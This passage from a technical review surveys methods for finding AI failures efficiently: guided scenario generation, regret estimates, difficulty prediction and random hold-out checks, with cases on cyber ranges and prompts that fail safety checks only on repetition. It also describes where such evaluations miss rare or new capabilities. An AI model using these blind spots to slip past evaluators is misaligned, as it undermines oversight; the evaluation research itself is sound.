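On generated maths problems, guided generation found the first failure several times faster than random generation. On generated reasoning questions, guidance made almost no difference, and one guided variant had a lower failure rate than random generation. Randomly generated reasoning questions already produce failures 20% to 30% of the time, so guidance can't find the first one much sooner.

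One of the random methods gives the generator the same instructions as a guided method but picks the example questions at random. This isolates the effect of selection, which the football experiment couldn't do for regret. On maths, the failure rate was 6.3% with random examples and 21% to 28% when the Gaussian process picked them, so the gain came from the choice of examples and not from asking for harder problems.

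When the search picked from a fixed set, the gain came with less variety, as the failures it found were more alike than those from random sampling. Generated failures were about as varied with guidance as without it.

Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the answers used to score the generated questions. Huang and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers to eight of them were wrong. On five of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake, so the automatic scoring missed a real failure. The researchers conclude that the reported failure rates are, if anything, too low. But the check pooled questions from guided and random generation, so it doesn't show whether the harder, guided questions contain more errors. An error in a generated cyber range, such as AISI's misconfigured router, would be harder to spot than a wrong answer in school maths.

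### Choosing agent tasks from their descriptions

Some strategies need neither results from the tested model nor a trained predictor. *Evaluating More with Less* compares fourteen of them, including random selection, on ten agent benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each. Each strategy orders the tasks before the agent runs. The study then uses published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark to check how each agent would have performed on the first 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks.

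Random selection was hard to beat at predicting an agent's overall success rate, but it was easy to beat at finding failures. The strongest strategy for that asks a language model to rate each task on five kinds of difficulty, such as how much reasoning it takes, and runs the hardest tasks first. With a fifth of the tasks, it found more failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks. Its best result was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, and the advantage shrank as the budget grew:

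| Share of the 500 tasks run | Failures found, hardest first | Failures found, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.0 | 14.1 |
| 20% | 53.0 | 27.4 |
| 50% | 94.0 | 68.6 |

All six strategies based on difficulty beat random selection overall. Running the tasks with the longest descriptions first also beat it, as did grouping similar tasks and taking one from each group in turn. Choosing tasks whose wording differed as much as possible generally found fewer failures than random selection.

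Hard tasks take longer, however, so the advantage of running them first mostly disappears when failures are counted per dollar. Running a fifth of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $80 with the hardest tasks first and $45 with random tasks. Hardest-first selection found about 0.66 failures per dollar, compared with 0.61 for random selection. The difficulty ratings cost another $8 but can be reused for every later agent. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, random selection found more failures per dollar (0.51, compared with 0.43). Taking one task from each group did slightly better than random selection on both benchmarks.

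In a capability test, the evaluator would reverse the order and start with the tasks that look easiest but are still hard enough to matter. These tasks may also be cheaper to run, but the study didn't test this.

The study also includes a strategy close to learnability. It picks the tasks on which other agents' success rate is nearest 50%, which is equivalent to ranking tasks by p(1-p) with p taken from those agents. This strategy found more failures than random selection on two benchmarks and fewer on the other eight, probably because the benchmarks differ in how often agents fail. On those eight, the typical agent fails more than half the tasks, so choosing tasks with a failure rate near 50% lowers the number of failures found. On the other two, agents fail about 30% of tasks, so the same choice raises it. The poor overall result is therefore not evidence against learnability when failures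 are rare.

### Small test sets for comparing models

Category partition was the best strategy in the same study for predicting an overall success rate. It sorts tasks by visible features, such as the software project and the length of the description, then takes one from each category in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, it was closer to the true rate than random selection on seven of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, its typical error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. With half the tasks, random selection was more accurate on both benchmarks for which the study prints results at that budget. Unlike random sampling, category partition is also not guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate.

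*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) reduces a test to one, two or three cases. Its method, RPOSST, starts from a table of existing agents' scores on every case. It looks for a few cases, and a weight for each, whose weighted score comes close to the score on the full test. To make the small test reliable for future agents, RPOSST treats the choice as a game. One player picks the cases and tries to keep the gap between the two scores small, while an opponent picks the agents and the weighting of the full test that make that gap largest.

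In a car-racing game with 46 opponents as test cases, the method nearly always chose the same two. One won about half its races, which separates average agents from each other. The other was a weak driver that only the worst agents lost to regularly. Testing against these two identified the same top agents as testing against all 46. The method was among the most accurate in every game that Morrill and colleagues tried. However, they compared it with other optimised selections, such as minimising the average error, not with random sampling.

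A test like this can rank models efficiently, but it is a poor way to look for a new capability. A scenario that no existing agent can complete doesn't show how the agents differ, so the method is unlikely to keep it, even though it may be the first scenario that a dangerous new model completes. The paper also uses the word "regret", but in a sense close to the one from bandit theory.

### Prompts that fail only on repetition

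Broadwater and Broadwater found that sampling five responses per prompt from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B missed many of the prompts that failed in 150 tries. They also asked whether an evaluator could guess which of the apparently safe prompts were worth trying 150 times.

They trained a model on the five responses per prompt, using each prompt's wording and meaning as inputs. The model scored only prompts from topics it hadn't been trained on. They excluded every prompt that had already failed, ranked the rest by score, and checked how many of the hidden failures were in the top 10%. A random 10% would contain a tenth of them on average.

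| Ranking | Qwen: gain over random | Gemma: gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |
| Similarity to prompts that failed | 2.40 times | 1.68 times |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 times | 1.64 times |

Among prompts that had passed for Qwen, 41% of those ranked in the top 10% later failed (201 of 493), compared with 16% of all of them. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% (40 of 561) and 3.8%. But three-quarters of Qwen's later failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top 10%, so a low rank is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

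The trained model barely outperformed a much simpler rule that requires no training and ranks each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that have already failed. Selecting prompts by length did worse than random selection on one tested model and nearly as well as the similarity rule on the other, so a rule that works for one model may not work for another.

A second benchmark, with 313 prompts, produced too few failures to be informative. When Qwen had a safety instruction, only two prompts had a hidden failure by the main experiment's measure, and the top 10% of prompts included one of them. By the benchmark's own scoring, the top 10% included 2 of 8. Without the instruction, the top 10% included 3 of 21 by the main experiment's measure and 2 of 16 by the benchmark's scoring.

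Errors by the automated judge may also inflate the gains on the main benchmark. If the judge tends to mislabel certain kinds of prompt, it will do so in both the 5 responses and the 150, and a model trained on its labels will learn to find those prompts as well as the ones that produce real failures.

### Failures rarer than 1 in 100

A dangerous capability may show up in fewer than one trial in 100, but most of these experiments involved much more common failures. The table reports different kinds of gains, such as trials saved or extra failures found, so only their rough size can be compared.

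| Experiment | Failure rate under random selection | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid | 1 in 110,000 | about 3,100 times fewer trials |
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | 1 in 1,000 | about 200 times fewer trials |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, Gemma | 1 in 160 | 1.9 times as many prompts |
| Huang and colleagues, maths, fixed set | 1 in 14 | 4 times as many failures |
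| Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen | 1 in 13 | 2.5 times as many prompts |
| *Evaluating More with Less*, hardest first | 1 in 4 to 3 in 4 | 1.1 to 1.9 times as many failures |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | 2 in 5 | 2 times as many failures |

The more often random trials fail, the less any method can improve on random sampling. If 42% of random trials fail, even a perfect method can find only 2.4 times as many failures. The modest gains at the bottom of the table therefore don't show that the methods would do badly when failures are rare.

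Only three rows in the table have failure rates below 1 in 100, and only one of those is for a language model, Gemma. A perfect ranking would have put all of Gemma's hidden failures in the top 10%, a tenfold gain, but the actual gain was less than twofold. The ranking was meant to identify prompts that would fail at least once in 150 tries. About 1 prompt in 26 did, so even this case involved a more common outcome than its failure rate suggests.

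The two large gains come from experiments with simulated bodies and cars. In those experiments, each scenario is a short list of numbers, and the predictor could learn from a long record of failures by earlier versions of the same agent. No experiment tested a language-model agent on long tasks that it fails less than once in 100 trials, which is the case closest to a cyber range where the model almost never completes the attack.

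The size of the gain matters a great deal at realistic budgets. With 200 trials and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, random sampling has an 18% chance of finding at least one failure. A method that doubles the failure rate among the chosen scenarios raises this to 33%, while a method as good as the 2018 search would almost certainly find one.

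## How accurate are regret estimates on scenarios that have been run?

Even after running a scenario, an evaluator can only estimate its regret. The tested model's success rate over a few trials is only a rough guide to its true rate, and the evaluator also has to estimate the best achievable score. An error in either estimate can lead a search to the wrong scenarios.

### A check on 2,500 scenarios

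Rutherford and colleagues checked the two common estimates, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting walls. The robot knows the goal's direction and gets distance readings up to six metres, but has no map. They ran their best agent trained with Prioritised Level Replay and maximum Monte Carlo on random scenarios, and collected 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then reran the agent on each one and compared its success rate with both estimates and with learnability.

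A scenario that the agent sometimes solves must be solvable, so true regret should fall as the success rate rises, except in the lowest band of success rates. The Maximum Monte Carlo estimate instead rose slightly with the success rate, and it did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to scenarios the agent had already mastered.

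Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions of its own return cause the problem, since both estimates depend on them. For example, a robot that sees only part of a room can't easily predict whether the route to the goal will be hard. A simplified case shows how this could produce their results. Suppose that solving a scenario earns a return of 1, that the agent has solved each scenario at least once, and that its prediction stays the same throughout a trial. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is then 1 minus the prediction, and positive value loss (PVL) is, on average, the success rate times that number.

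| Success rate | True regret | MaxMC, accurate predictions | MaxMC, always predicts 0.6 | PVL, accurate predictions | PVL, always predicts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the agent always predicts 0.6, maximum Monte Carlo gives every scenario the same score, and positive value loss ranks the scenarios in reverse order of regret. With accurate predictions, maximum Monte Carlo ranks them correctly, but positive value loss averages p(1-p), which measures learnability rather than regret.

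To show the practical effect, the table gives the agents' success rates, averaged over training, on the scenarios that the training methods had stored for replay.

| Scenarios | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Level Replay, PVL | 85% | 96% |
| Prioritised Level Replay, MaxMC | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 100% |
| Random | 69% | 99% |
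| Highest learnability | 59% | 61% |

On average, the agents solved scenarios with high estimated regret more often than random ones. The comparison isn't exact, because each method trained its own agent and some random scenarios may be impossible. Still, an evaluator who used either estimate to look for failures might find fewer than one who sampled at random.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to language models, because an evaluator would normally count successes over repeated trials instead of relying on predictions. It would apply if the evaluator, to save money, replaced the trials with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to succeed.

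### Exact regret and impossible scenarios

Rutherford and colleagues also trained the robot on scenarios chosen by a close approximation of its true regret. They used only solvable scenarios, which a program can identify by checking that the goal is reachable, and scored each one as 1 minus the robot's success rate. Robots trained this way did as well as those trained on scenarios chosen by learnability, both on hard random scenarios and on hand-designed ones. No other method matched learnability on both.

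Rutherford and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that the same score worked badly when they also included unsolvable scenarios, because it favoured the impossible ones. These all get the maximum score of 1, so if one random scenario in ten is impossible, a search that keeps the top tenth may keep nothing else.

Another score approximates regret but is zero for any scenario the agent has never solved. It did about as well as learnability with the robot but worse on XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid-world tasks. Like learnability, it excludes solvable scenarios where the model always fails. An evaluator who wants to keep those needs proof that they are solvable. A program can quickly find a path through a maze, but for a cyber range the proof would usually be a complete, successful attack.

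### Two newer estimates

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, split the regret of a single action into three parts: the error in the agent's estimate of what it could achieve from its current position, the immediate reward it loses by choosing the wrong action, and the later reward it loses by ending up somewhere worse. They argue that positive value loss captures only the first part. To capture some of the third, they train a second network to predict what the agent will observe next, and add its average error:

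estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

where α sets the weight of the new term. A scenario then scores higher if its behaviour is hard to predict.

Cho and colleagues built this estimate into ACCEL and tested the trained agents on 12 unfamiliar mazes. After 10,000 training updates, the new method's average success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used about 6% more computing time. The new method also did better after 10,000 updates than ACCEL did after 20,000.

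Some of that gain comes from a second change, which favours scenarios where practice also helps on other scenarios. That change is no use when the tested model is fixed. Estimates based on prediction error can also be too high. If a scenario contains unpredictable random events, the error stays high even for an agent that handles the scenario perfectly and so has zero regret.

Mead and colleagues start from a lower bound on regret. Suppose an agent gives itself a 50% chance of solving a maze. Partway through, it reaches a promising corridor and raises this to 80%, then takes a wrong turn and fails. If its predictions are accurate and the maze has no random events, some policy can succeed at least 80% of the time, by repeating the moves that led to the corridor and then acting as the agent normally does from there. Regret is therefore at least 0.3. When the only reward comes at the end and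 isn't discounted, the general form is

Regret ≥ max_t V(s_t) - V(s_0)

where V(s_t) is the agent's prediction at step t. Positive value loss would be zero for this trial, because the result was worse than every prediction along the way.

The score used in practice, maximised negative advantage, is an average over many stretches of a trial. The value for each stretch is the highest prediction within it minus the prediction or result at its end. Learned predictions can be too optimistic, so the score isn't a guaranteed lower bound on regret.

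Mead and colleagues replaced the older estimates in Prioritised Level Replay and ACCEL with the new score. Both methods then produced better agents in ordinary mazes. In mazes where some routes need a key, Prioritised Level Replay did extremely badly with either older estimate, but with the new score it beat every existing method they tested. Training on learnability also did poorly in these mazes, possibly because learnability uses only the final result of each trial.

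Only the score changed in these comparisons, so it must be responsible for the improvement. But the comparisons measure how well agents learn, not how close the estimates come to true regret. The older estimates had been useful for choosing among random scenarios, but Mead and colleagues also found that they worked poorly when a scenario generator directly maximised them. A search that optimises an inaccurate estimate can find the scenarios where the estimate is most wrong.

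### Weak references

An evaluator who compares the model with a reference policy doesn't need the model's predictions, but the reference may fall short of the best achievable score. The estimate is then

estimated regret = model's true regret - reference's true regret

so any weakness in the reference lowers it. In this invented example, the best achievable success rate is 1 in every scenario.

| Scenario | Reference | Model | True regret | Estimated regret |
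|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The model does worst on C, but so does the reference, so the difference between them doesn't reveal the problem. A regret-based search would choose A, where true regret is lowest. More trials wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same misleading difference more precisely.

Shared failures are a realistic concern with language models. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated most of the mistakes in Gemini 3 Pro's reference answers, so those mistakes looked like successes.

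A model's own best result can also be a weak reference. Mead and colleagues point out that maximum Monte Carlo needs enough trials for the highest score so far to be close to the best achievable one. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has an 81% chance of failing four trials in a row, and its best result would then be a failure.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Even a perfect estimate of regret can mislead a search. Beukman and colleagues use the term "irreducible regret" for the shortfall that remains because the agent lacks information, as in their two T-shaped mazes that look identical. In a simpler example from Monette and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 1 but chance or missing information keeps every agent at or below 0.7, so a regret of at least 0.3 remains however good the agent is.

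The search keeps selecting these scenarios because their regret never falls. Beukman and colleagues address this by searching in rounds. Once training has settled, they fix the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the chosen scenarios, remove those scenarios and look for the highest regret among the rest, repeating this until every scenario is covered. An evaluator could do something similar without training the agent, by setting aside scenarios whose regret turns out to be irreducible and searching the rest.

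To recognise such scenarios, the evaluator can give the reference the same information as the tested agent. Suppose an agent must delete one of two backups, and nothing it can see shows which one the company needs. A reference solution written by someone who knows the answer always gets it right, so an agent that guesses appears to have high regret. A reference agent with the same information would do no better on average across the two versions of the task, one for each backup the company might need. But if the tested agent could have asked the user first, the regret is reducible, and the failure to ask is a real finding.

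### Lucky estimates

With few trials per scenario, the highest regret estimates are partly luck. Take 1,000 scenarios where the model and the reference each succeed half the time, so that true regret measured against this reference is zero everywhere. The evaluator runs each of them four times on every scenario. A scenario shows a regret of 1 if the reference succeeds in all four trials and the model fails in all four. The probability of that is

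(1/2)^4 × (1/2)^4 = 1/256

so about four of the 1,000 scenarios will show the highest possible regret, and about 35 will show at least 0.75. An evaluator who looked only at the top of the list would see striking weaknesses that don't exist. The football search described earlier also used four repetitions and kept the highest estimates, so it was open to the same error.

Using more references can make this worse. If the evaluator runs ten such references four times each and compares the model with whichever did best, there is a 48% chance that at least one reference succeeds in all four trials. About 30 scenarios will then have an estimated regret of 1. Extra references make it less likely that a shared weakness goes unnoticed, but they also make it more likely that one of them scores well by luck.

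The evaluator can correct this overestimate by running the top four scenarios again and ignoring the original results. Their expected regret is then zero, like that of all the others. Suppose the set also contains one scenario where the reference always succeeds and the model always fails. About five scenarios will then have an estimated regret of 1 after the first round. Retesting each with four new trials of the model and four of the reference takes 40 trials, compared with about 8,000 for the first round. The scenario with the real weakness will have an estimated regret of 1 again, and there is less than a 2% chance that any of the other four will.

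This takes far fewer trials than running every scenario more often from the start. With 16 trials each for the model and the reference, the first round would take 32,000 trials, and three or four of the 1,000 scenarios would still have an estimated regret of at least 0.5 by luck.

Fresh trials don't correct errors from a weak reference or irreducible regret, because those errors recur in every trial. Fresh trials are also unnecessary when a single success answers the evaluator's question.

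### Retesting the worst scenarios

Rutherford and colleagues used fresh trials in their own test of how trained agents perform in their worst scenarios. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random scenarios that are known to be solvable.
2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Select the share, such as 1%, on which it succeeded least often.
4. Run it again on those scenarios and report the average success rate from the new trials only.

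The result approximates a measure called conditional value at risk, the average outcome within the worst share of cases.

Without the last step, even a uniformly good agent would look unreliable. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each scenario. In ten trials of each, it would by chance succeed six times or fewer on about 130 of the 10,000 scenarios, so the worst 1% would show an average success rate of about 58% in the first round. New trials on those 100 scenarios would bring the average back to about 90%.

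The new trials give an unbiased success rate for the selected scenarios, but because of chance results in the first round, some of these aren't in the agent's true worst 1%. They take the place of scenarios where its true success rate is lower, so the reported rate tends to be higher than the agent's true average on its worst 1%. Running more trials in the first round would narrow the gap.

In the robot experiment, agents from all the training methods had similar average success rates over the full set of 10,000 scenarios, but on the worst scenarios, the agents trained on learnability did clearly better than those trained with Prioritised Level Replay, ACCEL or random scenarios.

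The procedure selects by success rate, without running a reference. Because every scenario is solvable, a low success rate indicates high regret. Rutherford and colleagues could run at least 100,000 trials per agent because their simulator is fast. An evaluator with a few hundred trials could use the same steps, but would have to define the worst share more broadly.

### When subtracting a reference reduces noise

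On a single scenario, comparing the model with a reference usually adds noise. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, the model's success rate over four trials has a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting the reference's success rate, which takes another four trials, raises the standard deviation to 0.35. Running all eight trials on the model instead would lower it to 0.18.

Averages over many scenarios are different, because some scenarios are hard for everyone. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use regret to train a driving program against simulated traffic that tries to cause trouble. They compare its score J on each traffic scene with the score J_ref of a fixed earlier version facing the same attack. The variance of the difference across scenes is

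Var(J_ref - J) = Var(J) + Var(J_ref) - 2 Cov(J, J_ref)

Subtracting the reference score reduces the variance when 2 Cov(J, J_ref) is greater than Var(J_ref). If the two scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across scenarios. If the correlation between two scores is 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.19, so an average over 100 random scenarios has a standard error of 0.019 instead of 0.03. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 0.38, and taking the difference adds more noise than it removes.

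An evaluator who has already run the reference on every scenario can use regret to estimate the model's average score. The evaluator runs the model on a random sample of scenarios, measures its average regret there and subtracts that from the reference's average over all scenarios. If the model's and reference's scores are strongly correlated, this estimate is more precise than the model's average score on the sample alone.

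The formula gives no such benefit for repeated trials on one scenario. If the model and the reference run independently, their results on that scenario have no covariance, so the two variances add. Exposing both to the same random events, such as the same replies from a simulated customer, could create some covariance, but the randomness in each model's own output would remain.

Nie and colleagues had another reason to subtract the reference score. Raw scores would direct training towards scenes that are hard for any driver, but difficulty that lowers both scores equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Training raised their program's score on a hard set of driving tests from 77.45 to 80.05. But their main comparison of training objectives does not include a variant that uses the raw score instead of regret, so it is unclear how much the subtraction contributed.

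If the reference closely resembles the tested model, their scores tend to be correlated, which makes the regret estimate precise, but the reference also tends to fail where the model does. Nie and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the two choose actions with nearly the same probabilities in every situation, the estimated regret must be close to zero in every scene, including those where both crash. An earlier version of the tested model is therefore a convenient reference for measuring small changes between versions, but a poor one for finding weaknesses that both versions have.

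## When can regret be predicted for scenarios that have not been run?

Running a scenario gives a noisy measurement of its regret. In a large scenario space, most scenarios will never be run, so the evaluator has to choose among them by predicting their regret. How reliable a prediction is depends on how the new scenario relates to those already run.

| Unseen scenario | Example | What the prediction relies on |
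|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same distribution | Another office network from the same generator | Scenarios with similar features have similar results |
| Edited copy of a known scenario | The same network with one server moved | A small edit changes the result only a little |
| New kind of scenario | An industrial control system, after only office networks | An untested guess that the same things make it hard |

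Regret is easiest to predict for new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the training scenarios, and the evidence is also best for this case. Uesato and colleagues had about 60 million starting poses for their humanoid, so the poses their failure predictor ranked were almost certainly not in its training data. They trained their driving predictor on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, and it worked despite this modest change of distribution.

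Predictions for edited copies depend on smoothness, which ACCEL assumes but which fails in the maze with the locked door. It can fail just as easily in a cyber range. Replacing the one vulnerable program on a network with a patched version changes a single version number in the scenario's description but makes the attack impossible. An evaluator can test for smoothness by running some edited copies. Suppose the model completes 10 of 40 random scenarios and 20 of 40 edited copies of scenarios it has completed before. The edits then preserve some of what made the originals easy, but the prediction "same result as the original" is wrong for half the copies. This result also covers only one round of editing, and after fifty rounds a scenario may have little in common with anything the model has run.

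For a new kind of scenario, the evaluator has no results to check the prediction against until some trials have taken place.

### Learning from weaker agents

A predictor has to learn from examples of failure, and a reliable agent produces few. The humanoid fell once in 110,000 trials, so collecting 100 falls would have taken 11 million trials. Uesato and colleagues instead used trials from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often, and from runs with random noise added to its movements. They gave the network the stage of training and the amount of noise as inputs, so it could separate the effect of the starting pose from that of the agent's skill.

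This assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways. A pose that topples the half-trained humanoid should also be one of the riskier poses for the finished one. To show what the assumption provides, Uesato and colleagues describe a simple case where the failure probability is a product of two parts:

f(x, a) = g(x) h(a)

Here g(x) depends only on the scenario x, and h(a) only on the agent a. The table works this through with invented numbers.

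| Scenario | g | Weak agent (h = 0.5) | Final agent (h = 0.005) | Prediction for final agent if h is wrongly set at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40% | 0.4% | 4% |
| B | 0.4 | 20% | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The weak agent fails 100 times for each failure by the final agent, so the network needs only a hundredth as many trials to learn g. Learning h for the final agent is still difficult because it requires failures by that agent. In the last column, h is ten times too high, and so is every prediction. A still ranks first and C last, so a search that runs the top-ranked scenario makes the same choices it would make with perfect predictions. The error matters only to someone who uses the 4% as a forecast.

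Real failure probabilities don't factorise this neatly. Still, one result suggests the ranking was good even at the top. The search picks the highest-ranked scenario from a random batch. When Uesato and colleagues made the batches ten times larger, the search found failures 1.7 times faster for the median driver and 2.4 times faster for the median humanoid. If the highest predictions had mostly been mistakes, stricter selection would have slowed the search.

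### More predicted failure far from the data

A predictor can also be wrong because it has seen nothing like the scenario in front of it. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor that looks up the 32 most similar poses in its training data and gives each a weight w that shrinks with distance. The predicted failure probability is

(b + total weight of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + total weight of all neighbours)

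where b is a small number that the network learns. Say b is 0.01 and none of the neighbours failed. If they are close, with a total weight of 10, the prediction is 0.1%. If they are distant, with a total weight of 0.01, it rises to 33%, and with no weight at all it reaches 50%. For an agent that almost never falls, 33% is an enormous prediction, so the search will go and look at the unfamiliar pose instead of assuming it is safe.

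The safeguard depends on how the predictor measures distance. If its features leave out what is new about a scenario, the predictor will treat the scenario as familiar and give it a low prediction. In the patched-program example, a predictor that ignores version numbers would measure no distance between the two networks.

### Ranking by regret needs the right level

The argument about ranking applies to failure probability, but not necessarily to regret. Regret is the difference between two scores, so the ranking of scenarios by regret can change if one of those scores is off by a constant factor. In this invented example, a safe trial scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so regret is the model's failure probability minus the reference's.

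| Scenario | Model fails | Reference fails | True regret | Predicted regret if the model's failures are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Scenario B has higher true regret than scenario A, but the predictor ranks A first. Predictors trained on weaker agents are prone to this error because, as Uesato and colleagues note, they typically overestimate the probability of failure.

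The problem disappears if the reference never fails, because regret then equals the model's failure probability. It also disappears if the reference's failures follow the same g(x) as the model's and the model is still predicted to fail more often. Otherwise the evaluator needs two well-calibrated predictions, one for the model and one for the reference. The studies below predict success or difficulty rather than regret, so they support only one of the two.

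### Predicting language-model results on unseen tasks

The broadest test so far comes from Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, who collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, web browsing and hacking. They used item response theory, a method from school testing, to give each agent an ability and each task a difficulty:

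P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

They then tried to predict the difficulties without running any agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task description and wrote out its reasoning about the task. Five small open models then processed that text. The predictor used the entropy of their next-token predictions (a measure of uncertainty), the length and structure of the task description, and an embedding, which is a numerical summary of a text's meaning.

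The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within a benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Information used | New tasks from known benchmarks | Tasks from an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

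These predictions are weak, and they get weaker on a new kind of task. In a follow-up comparison with slightly higher correlations, the same type of predictor picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest, which is a more flexible statistical model, did slightly better than linear regression on known benchmarks but much worse on unseen ones (a correlation of 0.130, compared with 0.295 for linear regression), probably because it had fit quirks of its training benchmarks. Even for linear regression, the correlation varied a lot across unseen benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

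Krsteski and Meyer estimate, though, that the predictions use a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run each task ten times. A weak ranking that uses so few tokens may be worth having, provided the evaluator doesn't use it to rule scenarios out.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts success on four coding benchmarks using more than the task description. A language model also read the code the agent would work on, the tests that decide whether it succeeded, and a correct solution. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The extra material raised AUC from 0.786 to 0.845 on SWE-bench Verified but made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The builder of a cyber range usually knows the intended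 attack path, so a predictor could use it in the same way.

Predictions were again less accurate on unseen benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.763 after training on other tasks from the same benchmark, but at best 0.696 after training only on three other benchmarks. Using difficulties fitted to the actual results gave an AUC of about 0.91.

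Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC can make a predictor look better than it is when results from many agents are pooled. Strong agents succeed more often, so a predictor based only on each agent's overall ability will usually give successful attempts a higher probability than failed ones. On their data, assigning the same difficulty to every task still gave an AUC of 0.715. This particular problem doesn't arise when an evaluator tests a single model, because the agent's ability is then the same in every comparison.

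Another approach predicts results from what a task demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes ADeLe, a collection of test questions rated for the knowledge and kinds of thinking each one requires. The ratings use the same scales for every benchmark, so an evaluator can relate a model's past successes to the ratings and predict its result on a new question. In principle, this also works for new kinds of scenario, as long as the scales include whatever makes those scenarios hard.

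*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's own confidence indicates its accuracy when it makes predictions about individuals from tables of data. The probabilities that models gave were a better signal of accuracy on tasks where the model did well overall, so they are least useful where an evaluator most needs a warning. Some other measures that require no correct answers strongly indicated how well a model would do on a new task.

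### Capabilities that earlier models lack

Weaker agents helped Uesato and colleagues predict failures because those agents failed more often. In a capability test, the "failure" to predict is a completed attack, and weaker models complete fewer attacks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Before then, a predictor trained only on completions would have had no basis for distinguishing that range from one that no model could ever finish.

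Item response theory has the same limitation. The formula puts tasks in the same order of difficulty for every agent, so it treats a new model as an old one with more ability. It can't represent a model that suddenly becomes good at one type of attack while staying average at the rest. If no agent has solved a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty, and the estimate depends heavily on the method's starting assumptions. Ge and colleagues' method can predict results for a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold (the tools and prompts around the model), but not for an entirely new language model, which has no ability estimate until it has run some tasks.

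The method by Huang and colleagues predicts a model's results from those of other models, and choosing source models that were too different from the tested model increased the error in the estimated overall failure rate by up to 100 times. To prevent this, the method groups models by their results on other benchmarks, uses only those in the tested model's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three members. This rule can only detect differences that appear on those other benchmarks. A new model that answers ordinary questions much like its predecessors would be placed in their group even if it had learned to attack industrial control systems.

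An evaluator can recover some of the missing signal by predicting partial progress. Earlier models reached some of the milestones in The Last Ones, and they complete more attacks when told which services are vulnerable. Both kinds of result could help identify the scenarios that models are closest to completing. For propensity tests, a version of the model from before its safety training may fail more often, so it could serve as the weaker agent. In either case, the evaluator still needs to check the assumption that failures are related on the model under test.

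### Checking predictions on a random hold-out

The basic check is to set aside a random sample of scenarios, record the predicted regret for each, run them and compare the predictions with the measured regret. The sample has to come from the whole distribution, because scenarios the search picked can't show whether it was right to pass over the others.

Rank correlation measures whether the predictor ranks scenarios correctly, which is what matters for a search. Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match how often failures occur, which matters for forecasting, estimating regret and deciding when to stop. If 100 scenarios each have a predicted failure probability of 10%, about ten should fail. If 30 do, the predictor is badly calibrated, although it may still rank scenarios well. Broadwater and Broadwater use their scores only for ranking and don't claim they are calibrated.

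How well their ranking worked also depended on the model tested. When the ranking used only the wording of the prompts, its top 10% contained 2.48 times as many hidden failures as a random 10% for Qwen, but only 1.12 times as many for Gemma. A good result on an earlier model therefore can't replace a hold-out test on the current one.

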